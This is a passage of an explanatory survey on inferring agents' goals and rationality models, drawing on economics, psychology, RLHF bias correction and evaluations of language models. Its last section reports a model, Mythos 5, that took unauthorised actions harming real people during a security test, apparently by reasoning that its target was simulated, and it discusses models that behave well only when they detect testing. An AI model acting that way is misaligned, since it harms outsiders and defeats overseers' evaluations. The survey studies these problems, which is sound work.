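| Kind of explanation | Alice ends up at the second doughnut branch | Beth takes the long way to the café |
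|---|---|---|
| Preference | She likes the second branch better than the first | She likes a long walk |
| False belief | She doesn't know that the first branch is open | She was going to the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed |
| Temptation | She prefers the café but gives in on the way | She prefers the café and avoids the doughnuts |

Evans and colleagues ran two experiments on how people explain someone's walk. In the first, 120 participants saw two walks that indicated a preference for the café and learned that the walker knew the neighbourhood. They then rated explanations for two further walks, and rated temptation highest for both. In the second experiment, participants had none of this background information and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. False beliefs and preferences were more common than temptation in both the participants' explanations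 and the model's. Evans and colleagues attribute temptation's low score in the model to the narrow range of tastes it requires. The walks were nearly the same in both experiments, so the background information was the main reason participants favoured temptation in the first.

A third experiment used the set of three lunches described earlier, two at the doughnut shop and one at the café. Of 50 participants, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues count this as a majority, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Still, many participants didn't simply pick the shop the walker visited most. The model's figure depends on its prior, and rises if the prior makes very erratic walkers less probable.

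The walkers were imaginary, so the model could be checked only against people's judgments of them. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

### What conflicting choices have in common

Economists face the same difficulty when they advise on policy. They traditionally say that someone prefers $x$ to $y$ if they choose $x$ when both are available, but this fails if the person sometimes chooses $y$. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose keeping only the choices that don't conflict. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$, written $xP^*y$, if they never choose $y$ when $x$ is available.

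The word "never" covers different circumstances as well as different sets of options. These circumstances, which Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions, include the time of the choice, the default option, or an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. They may affect what a person chooses, but an adviser choosing on the person's behalf would not count them as part of the options.

If the walker in the third experiment could have gone to either place each time, neither is unambiguously chosen over the other. Both are unambiguously chosen over the noodle shop if it was also open on all three days.

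The relation can't contain a cycle, which would leave an adviser with no best option. Suppose that $xP^*y$, $yP^*z$ and $zP^*x$, and that the person is offered all three. They can't take $y$ because $x$ is available, or $z$ because $y$ is available, or $x$ because $z$ is available. They have to take something, so the three relations can't all hold. However, the relation need not be transitive. Someone may unambiguously choose $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$, but take $z$ when only $x$ and $z$ are on offer.

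This resembles a robust attribution, except that the agreement is across choice situations, not rationality models. Bernheim and Rangel also don't say that it reveals what the person really wants. They think an adviser should respect choices because they are choices. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim lists among the method's advantages that it needs no unverifiable assumptions about a person's underlying objectives. Green and Hojman's approach, which Bernheim and Rangel contrast with their own, is closer to robustness as defined here. It treats seemingly irrational choices as compromises between the person's conflicting preferences, and counts one option as better only if all these preferences agree.

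The result still depends on which choices the economist includes. Suppose someone chooses $y$ over $x$ a day ahead, but $x$ over $y$ on the day. One economist might discard the later choice, because temptation may have distorted it. Another might discard the earlier one, because people may appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the choices can't settle this dispute, and their framework allows an economist to keep both and accept that the ranking is unclear. But they concede that including every possible situation could produce so many conflicts that choices offer almost no guidance. Similarly, if every possible planner is admitted, an agent's behavior offers almost no guidance about its goals.

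### Preferences under limited attention

A person may never choose an option because they never notice it. The shopper who can't see the far shop always enters the near one, and so unambiguously chooses it, even if they would like the far one better. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) therefore includes attention in its model. The person has a stable preference and takes the best option they notice. The observer doesn't know which options the person notices, but assumes that removing an unnoticed option doesn't change which others they notice.

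Suppose a shopper chooses among three cereals, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The shopper takes $x$ when all three are on the shelf, $y$ when only $x$ and $y$ are there, and $x$ when only $x$ and $z$ are there.

The shopper chose $x$ from the full shelf but switched to $y$ when $z$ was removed. If the shopper had not noticed $z$, removing it would not have changed the choice. The shopper therefore noticed $z$ and still took $x$, and so prefers $x$ to $z$. Three rankings remain possible, and for each one the table gives a pattern of attention that fits the choices.

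| Ranking, best first | Noticed with all three on the shelf | Noticed with $x$ and $y$ | Noticed with $x$ and $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, $y$, $z$ | All three | Only $y$ | Both |
| $x$, $z$, $y$ | All three | Only $y$ | Both |
| $y$, $x$, $z$ | $x$ and $z$ | Both | Both |

The shopper may prefer $x$ to $y$ but overlook $x$ when $z$ is missing, perhaps because $x$ and $z$ come in the same bright box and two such boxes are easier to notice than one. Or the shopper may prefer $y$ but overlook it on the fuller shelf. The three choices are consistent with both explanations.

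The attribution "prefers $x$ to $z$" is robust because it holds under every combination of preference and attention that obeys the rule and produces these choices. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives the same result here, since the shopper never takes $z$ when $x$ is available. The approaches differ in the street with two shops, where Masatlioglu and colleagues' model does not determine the preference because the shopper may never have noticed the far shop.

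The attribution depends on the rule about attention, because without it the shopper might have noticed only the cereal they took each time, and any ranking would fit. The rule can also be false. If staff spread out the remaining boxes after removing $z$, a shopper who never noticed $z$ may still see different boxes afterwards. Like the normative assumptions discussed earlier, the rule needs evidence other than the choices themselves, such as camera recordings of where shoppers look.

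### Committing to one account of mistakes

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices alone cannot identify preferences, as Bernheim and Rangel note. For example, after a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, a gambler might be indifferent between a bet that pays $100 on tails and one that pays $150 on heads. If the gambler cares only about expected winnings, they must mistakenly believe that tails has a probability of 60%, because $0.6 \times 100 = 0.4 \times 150$. But the choice also fits a gambler who knows the odds and enjoys each dollar won on tails one and a half times as much as a dollar won on heads, and no bet on this coin could distinguish between the two explanations.

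Most people would say that the gambler is mistaken, because they assume that gamblers want money and don't care which side of the coin it comes from. With this assumption, they can use the choice to both identify the mistake and measure it. An economist who refuses to assume anything about mistakes can't say whether the gambler misunderstands probability.

This is the main argument for committing to one explicit model. Masatlioglu and colleagues add that judgements about what is good for people can seem compelling but be misleading when made without specifying how people choose. But a wrong explicit model can give a precise, wrong answer where a more cautious method would have left the question open. Committing to one model makes sense when there is separate evidence for it, as there is for the claim that gamblers want money. In the cereal example, picking one of the three rankings would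 be arbitrary.

In some situations, an observer can infer people's preferences with fewer assumptions about their rationality. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. For example, a doctor might treat patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20%. If the doctor decides optimally, they must consider missing an illness four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If every patient were clearly ill or clearly healthy, an observer could not infer this trade-off from the doctor's decisions. The paper proves that the trade-off is easier to infer when decisions are more uncertain, and that it can then be identified exactly even if the person does not decide optimally.

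### Discounting and beliefs in economic estimates

Economists who use dynamic discrete choice usually commit to one model. Rawat and Rust describe a decision-maker by a reward function, a discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to. They count 541 unknown numbers in this description for the earlier example with 10 states and 5 actions, far more than the 40 that the policy supplies. Economists commonly remove the extra unknowns by assuming a discount factor, assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and fixing the reward of one action in each state.

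One application is to serialised fiction, where readers pay for one chapter at a time. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) fixed the reward for leaving the series at zero. In a simplified version, a reader buys the next chapter 73% of the time, so under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, buying is worth 1 point more than leaving. The chapter after that may be good, in which case it is worth 10 points to the reader, or it may be worth nothing. If the reader discounts by $\gamma$ and gives a good chapter a probability of $q$, the reward for the next chapter itself, after subtracting its price, is

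$$r = 1 - 10\,\gamma q$$

| Assumed discount factor | Reader expects a good chapter with 10% probability | Reader expects a good chapter with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −3.5 |

All six combinations fit the behaviour perfectly. Depending on the assumptions, the reader either likes the next chapter or dislikes it and buys it only to reach the one after. If the author announced that the next chapter would be the last, a reader with a reward of +1 would still buy it 73% of the time, but one with a reward of −3.5 would buy it 3% of the time.

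The reward for leaving also matters. If readers hate to stop on a cliffhanger, and leaving is really worth −2 points, every figure in the table is 2 points too high. Rawat and Rust warn that such a mistake doesn't affect how well the model fits but can make its predictions about new conditions wrong. They also cite proofs that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits, so an economist may be able to rely on a prediction without knowing the reward.

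Economists can also test a model by checking whether it predicts behavior under changed conditions. According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues fitted their model to the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Such a prediction is better evidence for a set of assumptions than any comparison of models on the original data, because rewards that fit the control group equally well can predict different responses to the treatment.

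In professional tennis, the goal is clear enough that researchers can infer the players' beliefs instead. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) assumed that a server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then work out how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. They found that servers played suboptimally, and they attributed this to distorted beliefs. If they had assumed instead that professionals know the true probabilities, they would have needed another explanation for the same serves, such as a preference for serving to one side. The assumption that professionals care only about winning is much more plausible, but that judgement comes from knowledge of tennis, not from the serves.

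### Varying assumed rationality in human feedback

Developers of language models make a similar assumption when they train models on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. The developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually assume that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

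$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options, usually with the same $\beta$ for every comparison. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people's comparisons are systematically biased. One of their examples is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

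The largest test used about 29,000 questions that tend to trigger such biases, each with a right answer and a biased one. Horter and colleagues simulated the human feedback, with three comparisons favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the right answer. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, under different assumptions about $\beta$.

| Assumption about β | Right answers after training |
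|---|---|
| The same for every comparison (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1) | About 2% |
| Random for each comparison | About 2% |
| Lower for comparisons that seem biased | 68% |

Without this training, the model answered 42% of the questions correctly. Training under any fixed $\beta$ therefore made it much worse, and the four values led to almost exactly the same wrong answers. We would expect this from the theorems described earlier. If three out of four comparisons favour the biased answer, the inferred advantage of that answer is $\ln 3/\beta$, which is positive for every $\beta$.

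In the successful method, another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that bias influenced each comparison. The comparison then gets its own value,

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of $D$ at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ determines how sharply it falls. To see why this can reverse the ranking, suppose both answers start with the same score. Each comparison pushes the scores apart with a force proportional to its $\beta$. Three biased comparisons outweigh one sound comparison unless the sound one has a $\beta$ more than three times as high. With $k = 5$ and $\theta = 0.5$, for example, a comparison with a 10% chance of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.88 and one with a 90% chance gets 0.12, so the right answer wins.

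The more biased the feedback, the larger this ratio has to be. The method's share of right answers fell from 83% when half the comparisons were biased to 54% when five out of six were. The results also depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of right answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For the four biases on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its answers were systematically reversed.

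The study shows that the assumed pattern of errors matters more than the assumed amount. But its feedback was simulated, and its questions had right answers. A judge that recognises a logical fallacy can't tell in the same way whether someone who eats doughnuts really prefers the café. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that a language model risks being paternalistic when it reinterprets what people say they want, and they defend the method only for biases that psychologists have documented over many years.

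### How people judge the goals of others

Psychologists have tried to find out which rationality model people use when they infer goals from imperfect behaviour. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people films of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. They told participants the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each film stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

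When the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that was closer through the gap. The same movement didn't make that goal seem less likely when the wall had no gap. Participants evidently considered which route an efficient alien would have taken.

In a second experiment, 16 other people saw longer films and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier moment. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings from both experiments with the predictions of four accounts of how the alien behaves. The first three assume Boltzmann-like planning, while the last uses only the most recent move. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

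| Account of the alien | Judging as the film unfolds | Judging in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Has one final goal but may visit another place first | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Has a goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model in which the goal may change fits participants' judgements best. The first experiment alone hardly separates the three accounts that don't assume a single fixed goal, because they make similar predictions for most of the films. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) concluded in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier report of this work, that the first experiment ruled out only the single fixed goal. A model's high correlation with people's judgements therefore doesn't show that people use that model.

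The aliens in these films were fairly competent. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested how people interpret obvious mistakes. They extended Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' replanning model so that the agent could also slip while carrying out a plan or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. They analysed judgements from 18 people who watched an agent in the doors, keys and gems puzzle and 27 who watched one in the block-spelling puzzle.

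One film resembled the earlier maze example. The agent used its only key on the first of two doors on the way to the red gem and got stuck. As soon as it opened that door, participants became confident that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would fail. The Boltzmann model favoured the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. In another film, the agent stacked the letters PAER. Participants recognised a misspelling of "pear", but the Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to spell from that stack.

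Across all the films, the extended model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks, higher than any simpler model's. The simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake. For example, Boltzmann rationality matched people's interpretations of planning errors well when the agent corrected them after a step or two, since these errors look much like random slips.

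People did not always know that they were allowing for mistakes. When Alanqary and colleagues asked about the last two films, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes with the gems and 70% with the blocks, but they correctly identified slips in carrying out a plan only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the mistake.

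People also adjust their assumptions to the individual. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger found in *Beyond rationality* that observers quickly learn an agent's characteristic movements and ignore them when they infer its goal. Observers judged whether an unnecessary movement had a purpose based on how efficiently that agent usually moved, not on the path's own efficiency. An investigator could do the same by estimating an agent's habits in situations where its goal is obvious, then accounting for them where it isn't.

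These correlations don't measure accuracy, because they compare a model with people and not with the truth. Agreement among the people is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters gave them many of the same assumptions. Baker and colleagues told their first group that each alien was moving toward a goal. They told the second group that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, and a model of a much more erratic alien fitted that group's judgements best, with a $\beta$ of 0.5 instead of 2. Baker and colleagues suggest that the new wording may have caused this, although judging in hindsight may also be harder.

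Alanqary and colleagues rewarded accuracy by paying participants according to the probability they gave to the true goal. But the researchers had chosen the goals and designed the mistakes, so a good score is mostly evidence that participants and researchers agree on which mistakes are natural. The researchers also excluded two participants from the first experiment and five from the second for scoring too low or failing comprehension checks, which could make the remaining participants look more accurate and more alike.

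A better test would use real agents with goals recorded beforehand, and observers with different assumptions about rationality. Since judgements of rationality vary between cultures, researchers could show the same films of the agents to groups in two countries. If the members of each group agreed with one another but the two groups named different goals, at least one group would be wrong despite its members' agreement.

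## Evidence from trained AI systems

Developers know what they trained an AI system to do, so investigators start with partial evidence of its goal, which they rarely have for a person. The system may instead have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with the training objective. Investigators can learn more about its goal through experiments that could not be done on a person.

### Experiments that people cannot undergo

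Investigators can restart a language model from exactly the same point hundreds of times and measure how often it makes each choice. They can't do this with a person, who would remember walking down the street with two shops the day before. They can also change one detail of the model's surroundings, test its abilities one at a time, and examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

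Such experiments can rule out some rationality models. Investigators can put a full map in a system's instructions to test whether it missed the far shop, or mirror the street to test whether it has a habit of turning left. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that had to find its way past walls to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text, so a hidden goal can't explain any bad routes it took. Reflecting or rotating the grids made no significant difference to its performance. This counts against a habit of drifting in one direction, although a comparison of averages could miss a habit that helps on half the grids and hurts on the others.

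No experiment of this kind excludes the reversed model, so investigators still have to reject it on other grounds.

Observers may also need new rationality models, since most of those described so far represent human failings, and a language model can fail in ways that people don't. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) let language models measure a block any number of times before estimating its height. A person who took forty measurements would probably be determined to get the height right. Everitt and colleagues point out that a weak language model may keep measuring because it is stuck repeating its last output. An observer whose rationality models all came from psychology would mistake this repetition for persistence.

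### Predicting a system whose beliefs are unknown

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict its choices in a new setting, because these also depend on what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much can be inferred about a system's behaviour in one setting from its behaviour in another. They assume that the system always takes the action it expects will best serve its goal, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the setting where the observer watches it. The observer doesn't know the system's world model, which is its picture of what causes what.

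In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B, with the goal of helping as many patients as possible recover. A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%, so the system chooses B. Its developers then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that improves blood pressure. Blood pressure affects recovery, and 40% of the original patients had good blood pressure without the drug. The table shows two world models that the system might have. Each kind of patient makes up 20% of the total.

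| Kind of patient | Blood pressure without the drug | What cures them without the drug | With the drug, first world model | With the drug, second world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Good | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 3 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 4 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |

The two world models make the same predictions for everyone the system has treated so far, so watching it treat more patients like them can't reveal which model it has. The predictions differ for patients who take the drug. Under the first model, A would cure 20% of them and B would cure 80%, so the system would choose B. Under the second, A would cure 80% and B would cure 40%, so it would choose A.

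Bellot and colleagues calculate how far such beliefs can vary. The drug makes no difference to patients whose blood pressure was already good, so the system's experience with them still applies. It could believe anything about the other 60%. Patients with good blood pressure whom B cures make up 40% of the total, so the system must expect B to cure between 40% and 100% of patients on the drug. For A the range is 20% to 80%. If $G$ stands for good blood pressure without the drug and $R$ for recovery, the smallest advantage that the system could expect from B is

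$$P_B(G,R) - \big[P_A(G,R) + 1 - P(G)\big] = 0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4$$

The largest is $1 - 0.2$, or 0.8. Because the range includes both positive and negative values, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The prediction improves if the new setting resembles what the system has already experienced. Suppose that 90% of the original patients had good blood pressure. Suppose also that patients with good blood pressure whom B cured made up 60% of all patients, and those whom A cured made up 40%. The smallest advantage of B would then be $0.6 - (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.1$, and the observer could be sure that the system would choose B. This prediction is robust in the sense used here, except that the admissible set contains world models instead of rationality models.

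The range widens if the observer assumes less about the system.

| Assumption about the medical system | Range for B's expected advantage |
|---|---|
| Its beliefs about the original patients are exactly right | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Its probabilities for them are off by at most 0.1 | About −0.55 to 0.88, estimated by random sampling |
| It has its own idea of recovery, which covers at least 90% of actual recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
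| It has its own idea of recovery, which may have nothing to do with actual recovery | −1 to 1 |

The last two rows concern a system that has learned a goal other than the one its developers intended. Its observed behaviour still helps predict what it will do if the two goals are closely related, but not if they may be unrelated.

Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that doesn't notice small differences in value. If it overlooked any difference below 0.2, even an advantage of 0.1 for B would no longer be enough to predict its choice. Observing the system in several settings narrows the range. But if the observer knows that something about the patients will change but not what, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out either treatment.

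Knowing the goal and the rationality model is therefore not enough to predict what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions. For the same reason, an observer can infer the wrong goal from a choice the system makes in those conditions. An observer who sees it choose A for patients on the drug might conclude that its goal is no longer recovery, when it may only have the second world model.

### Goals recovered from language models

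A direct way to test goal inference on a language model is to train it towards a known goal and then try to recover that goal from its output. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They built a rule that scores how toxic a text is and trained the models to produce text that it scored as harmless. They then used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward function from the models' output.

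Their rationality model treats the trained model as an expert, whose outputs should earn more reward than those of the model before training. The inferred reward for a text $o$ is

$$\hat R(o) = w^{\top} h(o) + b$$

where $h(o)$ is the list of numbers with which the original language model represents the text. The method adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the expert's texts score higher than the others, with a double penalty when a toxic text comes out ahead.

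The inferred rewards classified texts as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the original scoring rule. However, the choice of examples made success likely. Joselowitz and colleagues used harmless outputs from the trained model as examples of high-reward text and toxic outputs from the untrained model as examples of low-reward text. A classifier fitted to such pairs would learn to detect toxicity even if training had given the model some other goal.

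On a simpler task, in which a model completed sentences with a kind or an abusive adjective, the researchers varied the mix of examples and added random noise to the inferred scores. The method tolerated moderate changes of both kinds. In every test they assumed that the trained model was an expert, so they did not check whether a different rationality model would lead to the same goal. They also used the inferred rewards to train new language models, which showed similar or lower toxicity than those trained on the original rule. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, but this result suggests that the inferred ones are good enough for reducing toxicity.

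Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, started from a model of human politeness instead. In their test, someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The language model learns how many stars out of five the speaker would give the cake, and picks one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The politeness model assumes that the probability of a remark $u$, given the true opinion $s$, is

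$$P(u \mid s) \propto e^{\alpha\,(\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}})}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. The three terms measure how well the remark conveys the opinion, how good it makes the baker feel, and how well it presents the speaker as honest or kind. The weights $\omega$ represent how much the speaker cares about each, and they are the goal that Murthy and colleagues infer.

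The inferred weights predicted answers not used for fitting with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. This shows that the weights matter within the politeness model, but not that the politeness model is right. Under a rival model, for example, the system might pick whatever people most often write about disappointing cakes. If that model predicted the answers equally well, the inferred concern for the baker's feelings would have much less support.

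A better test was to tell the language models which goal to adopt. Instructions to give informative feedback raised the inferred weight on information, as they should. Instructions to make the listener feel good mainly raised the weight on self-presentation rather than the weight on the listener's feelings. People showed a different pattern in the original study, where the weight on self-presentation was lowest, at 0.44, for speakers trying to be kind and highest, at 0.62, for those trying to be informative.

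Murthy and colleagues interpret the language models' pattern as a sign of sycophancy, in which a speaker cares more about seeming kind than about being kind. The pattern could also mean that a formula built to describe people doesn't separate a language model's motives correctly. They acknowledge that the goals in the formula may not be the ones that best describe language models. The inferred weight on information is more credible, because it changed with instructions much as it does in people.

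They also followed smaller language models through training. The inferred weights depended more on the starting model than on the set of human or artificial feedback used. An investigator who knew only the feedback would therefore have a poor idea of the result.

### Lack of ability or lack of a goal

If a system does a task badly, it may not want to do it well, or it may want to and be unable to. For human beings these explanations are hard to separate, but investigators can measure a language model's abilities on their own. Everitt and colleagues use such measurements to define goal-directedness, the extent to which a system uses the abilities it has towards a given goal:

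$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement was typically off by about 10%, so measuring repeatedly helped. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate a height when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that accurately. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 18 and the actual towers 17. The model's score would be $(17 - 15)/(18 - 15) = 2/3$, even if a more able system could have built towers of 19 centimetres.

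Every language model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task, and most of them built worse towers as a result. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and remarked that it should probably measure several times, but did not. The ranking of the models was roughly the same across four different tasks. Encouraging instructions improved performance, but it remained well short of what the simulations predicted. The tests date from March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method applies equally to them.

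The measurements rule out one explanation of the bad towers, that the models were trying to build tall towers but couldn't measure accurately enough. They don't show what goal the models had instead. Training may have rewarded short answers, as Everitt and colleagues note, and a system with the goal of brevity will stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal stated in the instructions, so they can't distinguish a system with a competing goal from one that hardly pursues any goal.

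The models may instead have had each ability but been unable to combine them. The researchers found that the models nearly always had the right plan, and that the length of the text in the larger task didn't explain the decline. These findings make this explanation less likely, though a model that starts with the right plan could still lose track of it.

Arghal and colleagues examined the internal activity of the language model GPT-OSS-20B to tell whether its mistakes came from a missing goal or a mistaken belief. The model made the best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids but only 79% of the time on the largest. They trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts what is on each square from the model's internal activity. Its map was right for up to 76% of squares. The map showed the model and its goal in roughly the right places but missed many walls.

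On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This would be valuable to an investigator because it replaces an assumption about the system's beliefs with a measurement.

One reason for caution is that a wrong map will make some bad moves look good by chance, especially since two of the four directions are often equally good. Another is that the system's moves fitted the real grid better overall, with 87% right compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. One would expect the opposite if the system were acting on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the probe's single best guess leaves out the system's uncertainty about where things are. When they allowed several guesses, the decoded map fitted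 the moves better than the real grid did, but allowing more guesses also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

The most direct test is to change the map inside the system and see whether the system moves differently. Changing the internal activity at the points where the probe had read the map, one layer at a time, had no effect on the moves. Larger changes, across all layers at once and at other points in the text, did affect them. The probe may therefore have picked up information that the system contains but doesn't use at those points.

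Another of their experiments shows how a belief can look like a goal. They placed a key on some grids that had no door, so the key was useless. The system still picked it up on 17% of its walks, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short, the system took the one with the key 67% of the time. Under the optimal model, an agent that makes detours for a key must value it. Arghal and colleagues suspect instead that the system learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it may pursue the key only because it expects the key to be useful.

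### A harmful action and the belief behind it

The difference between a goal and a belief became a practical question in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5. AISI had given the model a computer security exercise and internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it targeted someone unconnected to the exercise, though AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had described its target as a simulated part of the exercise.

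How much this reveals about its goals depends on whether it believed that description. Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 1 point to the system, harming a real person costs it $h$ points, and it thinks that its target is real with probability $p$. If it maximises expected value, it acts whenever

$$1 > p\,h$$

If it thought there was only a 1% chance that the target was real, its action shows only that $h$ is below 100, which is compatible with a strong aversion to harming people. If it was 95% sure that the target was real, $h$ must be below about 1.05, so it cares at most slightly more about the person than about the exercise.

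In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to raise $p$. They resumed the exercise in a simulation just before the harmful action and added up to 16 pieces of information to the system's summary of its earlier work, which suggested or stated that the target was a real person outside the exercise. The rate of harmful action didn't fall, and the system continued in every run they observed even with all 16 additions.

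They also asked the system direct questions about the same situation. With about four additions, it began to answer more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. If these answers express the belief it acted on, $p$ was high and $h$ was low. The table compares this assumption with three others.

| Assumption about the system's beliefs | What its behaviour then suggests | Evidence |
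|---|---|---|
| It believes its answers while it acts | It values finishing the exercise above avoiding harm | It often answered that continuing would harm a real person |
| It privately thinks that everything is simulated | It wants to finish, but its attitude to real harm remains unknown | The replay was in fact a simulation |
| It doesn't consider the question while it works | It wants to finish, and its concern for people doesn't come into play | Depending on the model, only 11–57% of harmful runs included reasoning about real harm |
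| It believes whatever allows it to continue | It wants to finish strongly enough to distort its reasoning | All its clearly invalid arguments supported the view that the target was simulated |

Järviniemi and colleagues favour the last account, which they call motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in those of any other model they compared, including less capable ones. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the target was simulated as the exercise went on, although the evidence didn't support this. If this account is correct, $p$ depends on the system's goals, so the observer can't set $p$ first and then work out $h$.

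The attribution "wants to finish the exercise" is robust across the four accounts, but "is willing to harm real people" follows directly only from the first. The overall probability of the second attribution is an average over the accounts, so an investigator's confidence in it depends largely on how much weight the first account deserves.

Answers to the direct questions can't determine this weight. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often continued in situations where they said a real person would be harmed. For three of the six, however, this gap between answers and actions mostly disappeared when the question was whether the target was real. A small change of wording shouldn't matter so much if the answers simply reported the belief behind the action.

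Mythos 5's behaviour did change when its summary also contained an explicit instruction not to continue. It then continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This result fits several of the accounts, because even a system that thinks everything is simulated has a reason to stop when instructed to. A probe that tracked the system's belief about its target during the exercise could help to distinguish between these accounts, provided that changing the decoded belief also changed the behaviour.

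In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 carried out the most serious kind of harmful action in 60% of runs. Of two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. The later models also recognised much more often that someone might be testing their alignment, so their lower rates may not mean that their goals had improved. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a system can recognise tests, good behaviour in any finite set of them can't distinguish a system that is aligned everywhere from one that complies only when tested.
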